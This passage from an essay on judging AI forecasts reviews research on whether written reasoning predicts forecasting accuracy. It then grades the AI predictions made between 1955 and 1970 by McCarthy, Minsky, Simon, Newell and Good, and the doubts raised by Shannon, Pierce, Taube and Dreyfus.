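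Readers of his post raised some good objections. One worked out that an industrial revolution in ancient Greece would have shortened the gap after the start of farming from about 12,000 years to about 10,000. This might move Hanson's next jump by a decade, well within his margin of error. The same reader doubted that the Greeks could have had an industrial revolution at all, since steam engines were toys until people had cheap coal and a use for them. Another thought the test was merely counting cases, because Hanson had about four to work with and Moore's law had about 25.

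The point about the margin of error is the most damaging. The judge has to estimate how much a different past would have changed the forecast, not just show that it would have, and compare that change with the uncertainty the forecaster admitted. Armstrong called the method "very informal and subjective". It works better for finding hidden assumptions than for rejecting a model outright. Armstrong and colleagues later suggested that even Moore's law might depend on such an assumption, the existence of a free market. When grading an old forecast, the judge should change only events from before the forecaster wrote, and should rely on what people knew about history at the time.

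### Do better reasoners make better forecasts?

In tournaments on world politics, careful reasoners forecast more accurately than careless ones, so grading people's reasoning can help us decide whom to trust. The difference in accuracy is small for a single forecast and much larger across a person's forecasts on many questions.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts, for example, whether a governing party would keep its majority, or whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Open Philanthropy explains that the possible answers to each question covered every outcome without overlapping, so Tetlock could calculate how well someone would do by guessing. The book's results mostly concern forecasts one to five years ahead.

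Tetlock contrasted "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, with "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that this difference in thinking style had the strongest link with accuracy. Hedgehogs scored −0.025, slightly worse than random guessing at −0.01. Better-known experts also tended to do a little worse. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog, foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Sophisticated statistical models still easily beat the experts, including the foxes. Because the study compared types of people, it doesn't show how to grade a particular argument.

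Later researchers studied forecasters' written explanations. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives two answers to a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un "goes to great lengths" to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The second forecaster had begun to take the outside view, because counting past launches can give a rough probability.

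Karvetski and his co-authors trained a program to detect such comparisons and ran it on 27,507 explanations by 485 people. They also used software that measures how far a writer deals with conflicting points of view, as signaled by words like "however". Both measures correlated modestly with the person's accuracy, at 0.18 for comparisons and 0.20 for conflicting views. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) In a larger set of tournaments, run from 2010 to 2015, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. These results support the grading sheet's rows on reference class and answers to critics.

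They also show that a judge shouldn't rely on a forecaster's own account of their method. In the last year of those tournaments, forecasters could tick a box to say that they had considered similar cases. The ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, while the program's analysis of what the same people wrote correlated at 0.33.

Cautious wording is a less dependable sign. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong and colleagues (2020) studied an online forecasting site and financial analysts' earnings predictions, and found that people who made more uncertain statements tended to be more accurate. Karvetski's group found the same for words like "maybe" and "perhaps" in their 2019 data, but in the larger set the correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. For the uncertainty row, a judge should look for a range or a probability and give little credit for words like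 "perhaps".

The largest of these studies is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026). They listed sixty features of reasoning and recorded in advance whether they expected each to be a good or bad sign. GPT-4o then scored 55,463 explanations, with a median length of 35 words, from 0 to 2 on every feature. The combined score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with the score, which is about 4% for forecasts and 26% for forecasters. Much of the difference is due to luck, which tends to even out over many questions.

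They then compared the score with other things that someone might know about a forecaster. These are the average correlations with accuracy over three pairs of seasons:

| Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of the forecaster's typical revision (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
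| Length of explanation | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record, if one exists, is therefore the best way to judge a forecaster. People who forecast human-level AI usually don't have one, so the reasoning score is a fair substitute. Forecasters who changed their estimates in small steps did better than those who made large jumps, which is consistent with the last row of the grading sheet.

The score was much better for identifying bad forecasts than for identifying the best ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, accuracy rose sharply from the lowest group to the third and only slightly after that. A judge can treat a very low score as a warning, but shouldn't read much into the difference between a good score and an excellent one.

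Forecasters in these studies may have left out their real reasons or invented better ones afterwards, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, and a correlation doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the accuracy. The tournament questions were about world politics, and people learned the answers within weeks or months. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts about AI over several decades, so we don't know whether the results apply to such forecasts.

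### When forecasters know that someone is grading their reasoning

If good reasoning goes with accuracy, rewarding forecasters for their reasoning may be sensible. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run, tested this in a ten-month tournament that began in August 2014. It randomly assigned 1,850 people to be scored on accuracy alone, on how well they followed the project's guidelines for good forecasting, or on both. Half of the guideline score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the participants' written explanations.

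The people scored on accuracy did best. The project averaged the forecasts within each group and gave the averages Brier scores on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. The accuracy group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the guidelines group 0.33. The gap between the accuracy and guidelines groups was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and it was even smaller between individual forecasters. The gap widened as the tournament went on.

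The guidelines group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. But when readers changed their forecasts, the forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group the writer came from. The guidelines scheme seems to have made people better at explaining themselves but not at forecasting.

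Earlier research on accountability had mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies in which people gave better-calibrated probabilities when they had to answer for them. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help people on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance, and sometimes made them do worse.

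The tournament doesn't show that we should judge AI forecasters by results. People in its accuracy group could answer as many as 137 questions and learned how they had done about three times a month, so they had plenty of chances to improve. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI gets one result, possibly after they have died. The tournament does suggest that a grading sheet will work less well once forecasters start writing with it in mind, because they can easily add a paragraph headed "objections". They would find it harder to fake a long public record of changing their minds.

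### Keeping the outcome away from the judge

Warning a judge about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so the judge needs procedures that hide the outcome, though none of them works perfectly.

**Hiding the author and the result.** Someone other than the judge can prepare the extracts, removing names and anything that reveals what happened. Removing names also guards against the halo effect, in which people who admire someone for one quality assume that person has others. Armstrong and colleagues recommend removing names from predictions by non-experts, whose arguments have to stand on their own. An expert's name can be relevant, because the expert's experience may justify a step that isn't fully argued. The judge could grade the text first, then learn who wrote it and reconsider only the steps that rest on expertise.

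This method is weakest for the predictions that people most want to grade. Anyone who reads a prediction that machines will do all human work by 1980 knows it was wrong, whoever wrote it. The method works better for obscure forecasts, and for judges who know little about the history of AI but enough about the subject to follow the argument.

A judge who receives only famous failed forecasts will look for mistakes and find them. Adding successful forecasts from the same years, on similar subjects and of similar length, makes it harder to guess which ones failed. But the selection can easily bias the comparison. The successes people remember are often the boldest or best-written ones, and comparing them with a random set of failures will make good reasoning seem to go with success more often than it does. It is safer to choose the forecasts by date and topic before checking how they turned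 out.

**Using several judges.** If two people grade the same forecasts separately, we can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who both give mostly good marks will often agree by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

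Karvetski and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that tournament forecasters who rated each other's explanations from 1 to 5 had an average kappa of only 0.24. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, pairs of raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but they would have agreed roughly 64% of the time by chance, so kappa was just 0.12. Two AI models that marked the sixty signs as present or absent did better, with a kappa of 0.56. This may be partly because it is easier to agree on whether an explanation mentions past cases than on whether it is good, which is an argument for grading the rows of the sheet separately.

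Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The human raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost no connection with a forecast's accuracy. They paid hardly any attention to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast when all the signs were considered together. Their average ratings correlated at 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the AI's score. In a newer set of forecasts, where raters judged how helpful an explanation was, they did slightly better than the AI on single forecasts, at 0.19 to 0.16. A judge can correct for the known faults by using extracts of equal length and checking for overconfidence separately. Using more judges will not remove hindsight bias, because they all know what happened.

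One way to avoid hindsight is to grade forecasts with a language model whose training data ends before the outcomes. Karvetski and colleagues worried that GPT-4o might have given good marks to forecasts because its training data showed that they had come true. They therefore tested the scoring system on questions that resolved in the summer of 2025, well after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations held up fairly well, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

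That solution isn't available for the classic AI predictions, because any ordinary language model has been trained on text about what happened to them. A judge would need a model trained only on text from before the forecast. Even then, the result could leak into its training through a later edition with the wrong date on it, or through modern examples that its developers used to teach it to answer questions. The model would also reflect the opinions of its period. If most writers in 1955 were too hopeful about computers, it would probably give the Dartmouth proposal a better mark than a diligent reader at the time should have.

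## The optimists of 1955 to 1970

To grade the early AI forecasts, we need to know which programs existed when each forecaster wrote and which doubts had already appeared in print. Both changed a good deal between 1955, when there was hardly any AI, and 1967, when researchers had a decade of results, so a forecast that was reasonable at the start of that period could have been careless by the end.

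### The Dartmouth conjecture and the Dartmouth summer

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first was a conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The second was that ten people would make "a significant advance" in one summer. The organisers' goals included getting machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

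"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) conjectures that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but gives no date for this. For the summer itself, it predicts only a significant advance on one or more problems, not a thinking machine.

The organisers divided the work into seven topics and were frank about how little they had on most of them. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out an example. They suggested that creative thinking is orderly thinking with some guided randomness added, and called this idea "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete". Armstrong and colleagues wished the proposal had shown more humility. The organisers were humble about their ideas, but not about how much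 they could achieve that summer.

They had excellent credentials in computing. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had helped design the IBM 701, a computer then in wide use. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and McCarthy had studied Turing machines and how machines use languages. None of them was a linguist, although language was the first item on their list.

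The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. Shannon later put the number of neurons in the brain at ten billion, or about 136,000 for every bit. Armstrong and colleagues therefore argue that the proposal implicitly assumed most of the brain's processing is wasted, which they think was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong in 1955. The organisers partly acknowledged this assumption. They wrote that the machines of the time might be too slow and small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs. They deserve credit for raising the issue, but they gave no reason for thinking that programming was the bigger obstacle.

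McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than they had thought. But the schedule, read literally, did not so clearly fail. Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that Rochester and a colleague, Herbert Gelernter, built a geometry program that closely followed a proposal Minsky had written up in December 1956. A generous judge could call that a significant advance on one problem, even if it took more than a summer.

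### What the first programs could do

By 1957, forecasters could base their predictions on some working programs. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so they gave the program heuristics, or rules of thumb. One of these, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was to compare the present state with the goal and choose a step that reduced the difference. Simon had learned to program only in the summer of 1954, and after getting that far in two or three years, he could easily have thought of ten more years as a long time.

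Other programs followed, and anyone watching the field could see machines doing something new every year or two. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers better with experience, and by 1961 Minsky had reported that game-playing machines occasionally beat their designers. Gelernter and Rochester's program saved work by checking whether an intermediate statement held in a diagram before trying to prove it, and dropping the statement if it did not. Another program learned to tell the letter A from the letter O.

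A careful reader would also have noticed how modest the results were. Minsky described the theorems that machines were proving as "of rather undistinguished character". Samuel, who had built one of the field's most impressive programs, argued publicly in 1960 that machines do not think, because they do only what people instruct them to do. (Minsky answered that programmers cannot foresee everything that follows from their instructions.)

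Two beliefs made these results seem more important than they were. One was that the principles behind great chess would explain intelligent behaviour in general. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young researchers expected this. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought it was no use complaining afterwards that somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Under the diligence standard the complaint is fair, since anyone could have checked this in 1957 by meeting players at a chess club.

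The other belief was that tasks hard for people would also be hard for machines, so English looked no harder than the mathematics that computers could already do. Researchers later recognised that abstract reasoning takes little computation while seeing and moving take an enormous amount, which they call Moravec's paradox. The Dartmouth group had a good excuse for not knowing this in 1955, but the excuse was weaker by 1961, when Shannon was saying in public that computers were good at long calculations and unusually bad at recognising patterns.

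### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

On November 14, 1957, Simon made four predictions with a ten-year deadline in a talk at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Computers had dealt almost entirely with well-structured problems. He claimed that researchers were now learning to program them to handle ill-structured ones too, and that people were no longer alone in having intuition and insight.

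He called these "very strong assertions," warned the audience that successful examples were still very few, and then listed the examples. This was good practice, and it lets a judge compare each prediction with the evidence he had for it.

**A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it.** By Simon's account, several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of chess by 1957. Shannon had already estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10^120 possibilities, so progress had to come from better heuristics. Nobody knew how quickly those would come. According to Dr. Dobb's, Simon and Newell's own chess program needed more than an hour for each move in 1959. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the prediction's deadline.

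**A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem.** The Logic Theorist was direct evidence that a machine could find proofs, but much weaker evidence that one could find a theorem mathematicians would call important. The prediction failed, and AI systems proved important new theorems only decades after the deadline.

**A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.** The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and a judge whom Simon trusted found the results aesthetically interesting. Of the four predictions, this one went the least beyond the evidence. It is also the hardest to score, because Simon did not say which critics, or how many, had to accept the music.

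**Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about such programs.** Conversable Economist leaves out "about such programs", which makes the prediction almost impossible to get wrong, since any theory written in words would count. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full version, which failed. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In an average week in the mid-1960s, its staff used their computer for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The idea of the mind as a computer spread through psychology after personal computers arrived in the late 1970s. Simon later blamed the delay partly on the lack of computers on most campuses, which he could have observed in 1957.

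Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming, criticized the predictions within months. He worked at the Rand Corporation, which also employed Newell. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), he proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for people who make predictions, which was never to make negative ones. He also thought it irresponsible to write of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell promised to answer the charges that they had been incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They said they used the words in exactly the sense people use them about humans. That explains what they meant, but it would not help a reader decide whether ten years was long enough.

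Simon never gave up the predictions. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. At least three of the four had missed their deadline. His claim would be easier to defend if he had predicted only the direction of progress, but he had also given a date. His later defense of the predictions counts against him as a forecaster, but not against the 1957 talk.

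### I. J. Good's changing dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was more careful with numbers. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he guessed that a useful artificial brain was about twenty years away, but he gave a wide range. He thought it more likely than not that someone would succeed within a century. Once such a machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress would follow.

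His later dates, which Muehlhauser collected, show how the forecast moved:

- In 1962, Good put the explosion in 1978, with a cost somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion.
- In 1965, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century.
- In 1970, he expected that machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

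In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his central date sixteen years later. He was responding to slow progress, as a forecaster should, but anyone who had noticed the pattern might have wondered whether he was responding enough. His last range ended in 2004. The 1965 forecast is harder to fault because it gave only slightly better than even odds, and such forecasts should be wrong almost half the time.

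Good's reasons varied in quality. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play checkers at all. After that, he thought, a human baby would need a much more expensive machine of the same sort, and a baby Newton only slightly more money. This is very close to Moravec's paradox. But if the lizard was the hard part and nobody had begun to build one, his forecast of sixteen years was strangely short.

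Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) set out the explosion argument more fully. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He added that building the first one would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. The argument is a scenario, so his missed dates do not count against it. He had also seen in 1959 that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wanted the machines to have "the aim of serving human beings".

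### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* is the best evidence of what an optimist knew at the time. He thought that intelligent machines would strongly influence, and quite possibly dominate, the coming era, but he declined to guess when. Most of the paper is about the obstacles, mainly the number of possibilities a program has to search. He calculated that a computer made from every particle in the galaxy would be too slow to search chess completely, so better hardware alone could not solve the problem.

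His proposed answer was planning, and he supported it with arithmetic. Suppose that a solution takes twenty steps and that there are ten choices at each step. A blind search may have to examine 10^20 sequences. If the program can first find four intermediate goals, evenly spaced, it needs only five searches of four steps each:

$$5 \times 10^4 = 50{,}000$$

Even if the program tried a million bad plans before it found a good one, the search would still be billions of times shorter. The argument is sound if a program can find useful intermediate goals, but Minsky admitted that researchers knew very little about how to choose them. He also described the field's central problem more clearly than most of its critics did when he said he expected every simple idea for building an intelligent machine to fail "rather sharply" at some modest level of difficulty.

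He was less cautious about neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He expected that networks starting with very little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs at problem solving. The networks he knew were tiny, and he had worked on them himself, so some doubt was reasonable, but it was unreasonable to say "never". Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks, although engineers have put far more thought into their structure than anyone had in 1961.

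In 1961 Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass people within our lifetime. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. His evidence was that machines could play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics, and deal with expressions in ordinary language.

By 1967, there was considerable evidence against Minsky's optimism. In 1966, an American advisory committee had reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and none in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for the work. Hubert Dreyfus had published his critique in 1965. The ten years Simon and Newell had given for a computer to become chess champion were almost over, and no computer was close. Their forecast was especially relevant because they were Minsky's colleagues and had used the same kind of evidence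 to predict success at a much narrower task. What Minsky had learned since 1961 should have made him less confident.

### What Shannon and Pierce doubted

Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, so his doubts came from inside the field. At a panel discussion in 1961, he agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly. But he pointed out that making one machine imitate another requires a full description of the second, and nobody could describe the brain in that detail. He accepted the Dartmouth conjecture but thought its main condition was far from being met.

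Shannon also suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer. The machines of the time did one small operation after another, and a single wrong connection could stop them working, whereas the brain does many things at once and survives a lot of damage. He imagined a computer in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. He thought the parts would probably be available within a decade, but that the design might be very hard for people to invent. As a forecast of modern neural networks, this was at most half right. They do spread function over many units, but they run on fairly ordinary digital chips.

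In 1963 Shannon said that machine translation was mediocre and that a computer would need at least a primitive notion of meaning to do it well, a step he called "rather formidable." He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs over the next ten or twenty years. He expected little that was spectacular from simulated nerve nets in the same period, since the largest had a few thousand cells and nobody would have known how to connect ten billion. He also warned that forecasts of technology are usually too conservative, because people extend straight lines when growth is exponential. His doubts about timing are more persuasive because he was not a pessimist by temperament.

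The other doubter on the panel was John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs and began by saying he was no expert on computers. When he described the limits of existing programs, McCarthy objected that his picture was "static" and relied on machines and methods that were already going out of date. Pierce said he was not at all converted and answered McCarthy point by point. Minsky then offered some bets. He thought an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. (A Samsung phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) Pierce called these "nice bets" and asked how long everyone would have to wait.

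That was the right question. McCarthy was correct that computers would change enormously, and Minsky would have won his bet on printed letters, but Pierce could not tell from either point how many years anything would take. His reply also shows that an outsider could argue effectively with the leading experts by asking for the missing step. However, Shannon and Pierce are not quite independent witnesses, since both had worked at Bell Labs.

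### Could a careful reader have known better?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that in 1955 there were "no solid grounds" for arguing that a computer could not do what the Dartmouth group proposed. Muehlhauser considers what he would have believed if he had studied AI in the 1950s and 1960s. If he had spent less than 15 hours on it, mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he is unsure whether he would have come to share their optimism. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, as an analyst for a major funder might have, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

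These verdicts conflict less than they seem. Armstrong and colleagues are judging 1955, while Muehlhauser is most confident about the years after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. They are also judging different claims. A lack of grounds for calling something impossible is a good defence of the conjecture but does little to support the schedule, because anyone who expects a significant advance in two months needs positive evidence that the problem is easy. Armstrong and colleagues partly concede this when they say it would have been equally plausible in 1955 to suppose that researchers had solved the easy problems first.

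Suppose a reader in 1955 had Muehlhauser's 40 hours. There were no real AI programs to study and no published assessment by Shannon. The reader could have found what philosophers had written about the subtlety of the mind, the size of the IBM 701's memory, and perhaps some examples of ambitious projects that ran late. That would have been enough to doubt a two-month plan, but hardly enough to tell whether human-level AI would take twenty years or two hundred.

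By 1963 a reader could have learned much more in the same 40 hours by studying Minsky on the explosion of possibilities, Bellman's letter, the panel discussion and Shannon's survey of the field. Even a popular account was informative. In *Will the computer outwit man*, an article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) told business readers that researchers were working on the assumption that, with enough observation and experiment, they could instruct a computer to process information as people do. A reader who noticed the word "assumption" would have known to ask whether the assumption was justified.

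The number of hours cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Simon and Minsky had spent years on the subject and remained optimistic. Muehlhauser's imagined analyst has a different job, which is to estimate how long the work will take, and has no programs of their own to be proud of.

Hindsight affects both assessments. Armstrong and colleagues tried to set aside what they knew, but they reconstructed the organisers' reasons from a short document and admit that this is partly subjective. When Muehlhauser looked for early sceptics in 2016, he already knew that the sceptics about timing had been right. He cites Dreyfus as naming Shannon among the doubters, but no reader had that pointer before 1965. A reader in 1961 would also have come across bad arguments for doubt, such as the librarian Mortimer Taube's claim that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence, and might have concluded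 that the critics were uninformed. Muehlhauser acknowledges that he can never know how Dreyfus's work would have seemed to him without knowledge of the fifty years that followed.

That reader also had less reason to distrust experts. Long-range forecasting was fashionable and well funded, and Tetlock's evidence against expert forecasters was still decades away. Muehlhauser wonders whether he would have given the boldest predictions a 10% chance. That seems about right for a diligent reader in the early 1960s. It is high enough to take the possibility seriously, but far below the confidence of Simon in 1957 or Minsky in 1967.

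### Separate grades

The grades below are based on the diligence standard because all these forecasters spoke as experts. The grades are rough, and another judge could reasonably raise or lower several by a step.

| Prediction | Reasoning when made | Result by the deadline | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conjecture, 1955 | **Good.** Labelled as a conjecture, with no solid evidence against it | No deadline | Largely borne out |
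| Dartmouth schedule, 1955 | **Fair.** A modest target, but no allowance for delay | Disappointed McCarthy; arguable on the wording | Unchanged |
| Chess champion, 1957 | **Poor.** Nothing to connect beginners' chess with a ten-year deadline | Failed | True since 1997 |
| Important theorem, 1957 | **Fair.** Relevant evidence, stretched too far | Failed | True |
| Music, 1957 | **Fair.** Close to the evidence, but vague | Unclear | Still depends on the critics |
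| Psychology, 1957 | **Poor.** Took no account of how few psychologists had computers | Failed | Influential idea, but the wording claimed more |
| Good's dates, 1959–1970 | **Fair.** Honest ranges and real revisions, with little support for the central dates | Ranges missed; the 1965 odds less clearly wrong | No machine yet far surpasses people at everything |
| Minsky on "our lifetime", 1961 | **Good.** Knew the obstacles and claimed little | Nobody can score "may" | Unchanged |
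| Minsky on neural networks, 1961 | **Poor.** Some grounds for doubt, none for "never" | No deadline | False |
| Minsky on "a generation", 1967 | **Poor.** Certain, despite a decade of contrary evidence | Failed | Much closer to true, decades late |

The last column shows why a judge should separate what machines could eventually do from when they would do it. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the Dartmouth tasks. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counted chess as the only one of the four 1957 predictions to have come true at all. Both assessments are now out of date. AI models hold conversations, write programs, prove theorems and help researchers build their successors, which covers most of what the organisers hoped for in 1955. The predictions with deadlines of 1956 or 1967 were still wrong about the timing.

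The organisers' conjecture that a machine could simulate intelligence has held up well, but they were largely wrong about how people would get it to do so. They thought that people would first describe each feature of intelligence precisely and then program a machine to simulate it. Engineers instead got language and much else by training networks on huge amounts of text, without ever writing down how understanding a sentence works. Nobody wrote the trained networks by hand, and researchers still understand only parts of them, although one could argue that a network is itself a precise description, since it consists entirely of numbers that anyone can copy.

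## The sceptics from Dreyfus to Lighthill

The sceptics' reasoning needs grading too, because a forecaster can be right for bad reasons. Sceptics often look wiser than the optimists because AI did disappoint for several decades. Between 1961 and 1973 they included a librarian, a philosopher, a committee on translation, two leading AI researchers and an expert on fluid dynamics. Some made narrow claims that readers later treated as broad ones, and others drew overly broad conclusions from their own narrow claims.

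### Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the first book-length attacks on AI in 1961. His main argument, like John Lucas's in the same year, was that Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never seems to answer the obvious reply that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too.

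Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because words don't match one for one between languages, and that computers cannot have intuition. He was right that translation would be hard. But to explain why a computer could not have something like intuition, he mostly went back to Gödel. He then seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser found the first four chapters so unpersuasive that he read no further.

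### Dreyfus on early success and stalling

Hubert Dreyfus looked much more closely at what researchers had done. According to Brey (2001), his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, the research organisation, which hired Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the field to the alchemists' attempts to turn lead into gold. He argued that researchers kept having an early, dramatic success with simple tasks, predicting much more, and then running into difficulties they had not expected. He had plenty of examples:

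- **Chess.** In 1956 a program beat a weak player on a board of six squares by six. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement was that machines played badly on a full-sized board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.
- **Problem solving.** The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems its authors gave it. In 1960, Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The three years passed without any.
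- **Translation.** Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries. Five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, and programs still could not use context to choose the right meaning of a word.

Dreyfus also checked reported successes. One prominent scientist had praised Gelernter's program, saying it had found a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians attributed the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

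This was a good use of the outside view, but the pattern was less regular than he made it sound. He said it ran through the whole field, then admitted that his fourth area, pattern recognition, had had no simple early success. The other histories covered only about ten years each. They gave good reason to doubt the next optimistic forecast, but much weaker reason to expect the field to stay stuck.

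### The box in the pen

Dreyfus also had an explanation for the stalling, and he took his best example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation. A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any English speaker knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary and a grammar do not contain that fact. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give the computer an encyclopedia of everything people know, because the number of such facts is practically infinite. Dreyfus added that even if a machine could store them all, it could never search the whole list for each ambiguous word.

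He thought people avoid the problem by making meanings only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" might mean pressing up close from a parent to a child in a crowd, or staying within a mile from one scientist to another at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A program that has to settle each word's meaning before moving on goes in circles, because each meaning depends on the others. Betting on horses raises a similar difficulty. Age, jockey and past performance are usually enough, but now and then it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list all such possibilities in advance.

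These arguments led Dreyfus to fairly specific expectations. He expected progress where the rules and facts were explicit, as in logic, simple games and reading a typed page, and trouble with natural language and everyday problems. Muehlhauser quotes the AI historian Daniel Crevier, who concluded that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s proved useful only for carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. That is close to what Dreyfus had predicted, and it happened for the reason he gave.

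### Where Dreyfus went too far

Dreyfus went on to argue that everyday language and other activities without fixed rules were "totally intractable" for digital computers. He said these activities would need an entirely different sort of machine, and that the only existing example was the human brain.

His arguments did not establish this. He had shown why a program that searches through explicit lists would struggle with language, but a digital computer can do other things. He came close to saying so himself when he accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle solve the equations describing it. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. That was reasonable in 1965, but it meant the obstacle was a lack of knowledge and computing power, which people might acquire,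 rather than a limit on digital machines as such.

Bar-Hillel was more careful. He believed machines would never consistently translate well unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Dreyfus quoted this, but argued that learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack. Today's language models run on digital chips and learned to handle context, so Bar-Hillel's condition has held up much better than Dreyfus's conclusion.

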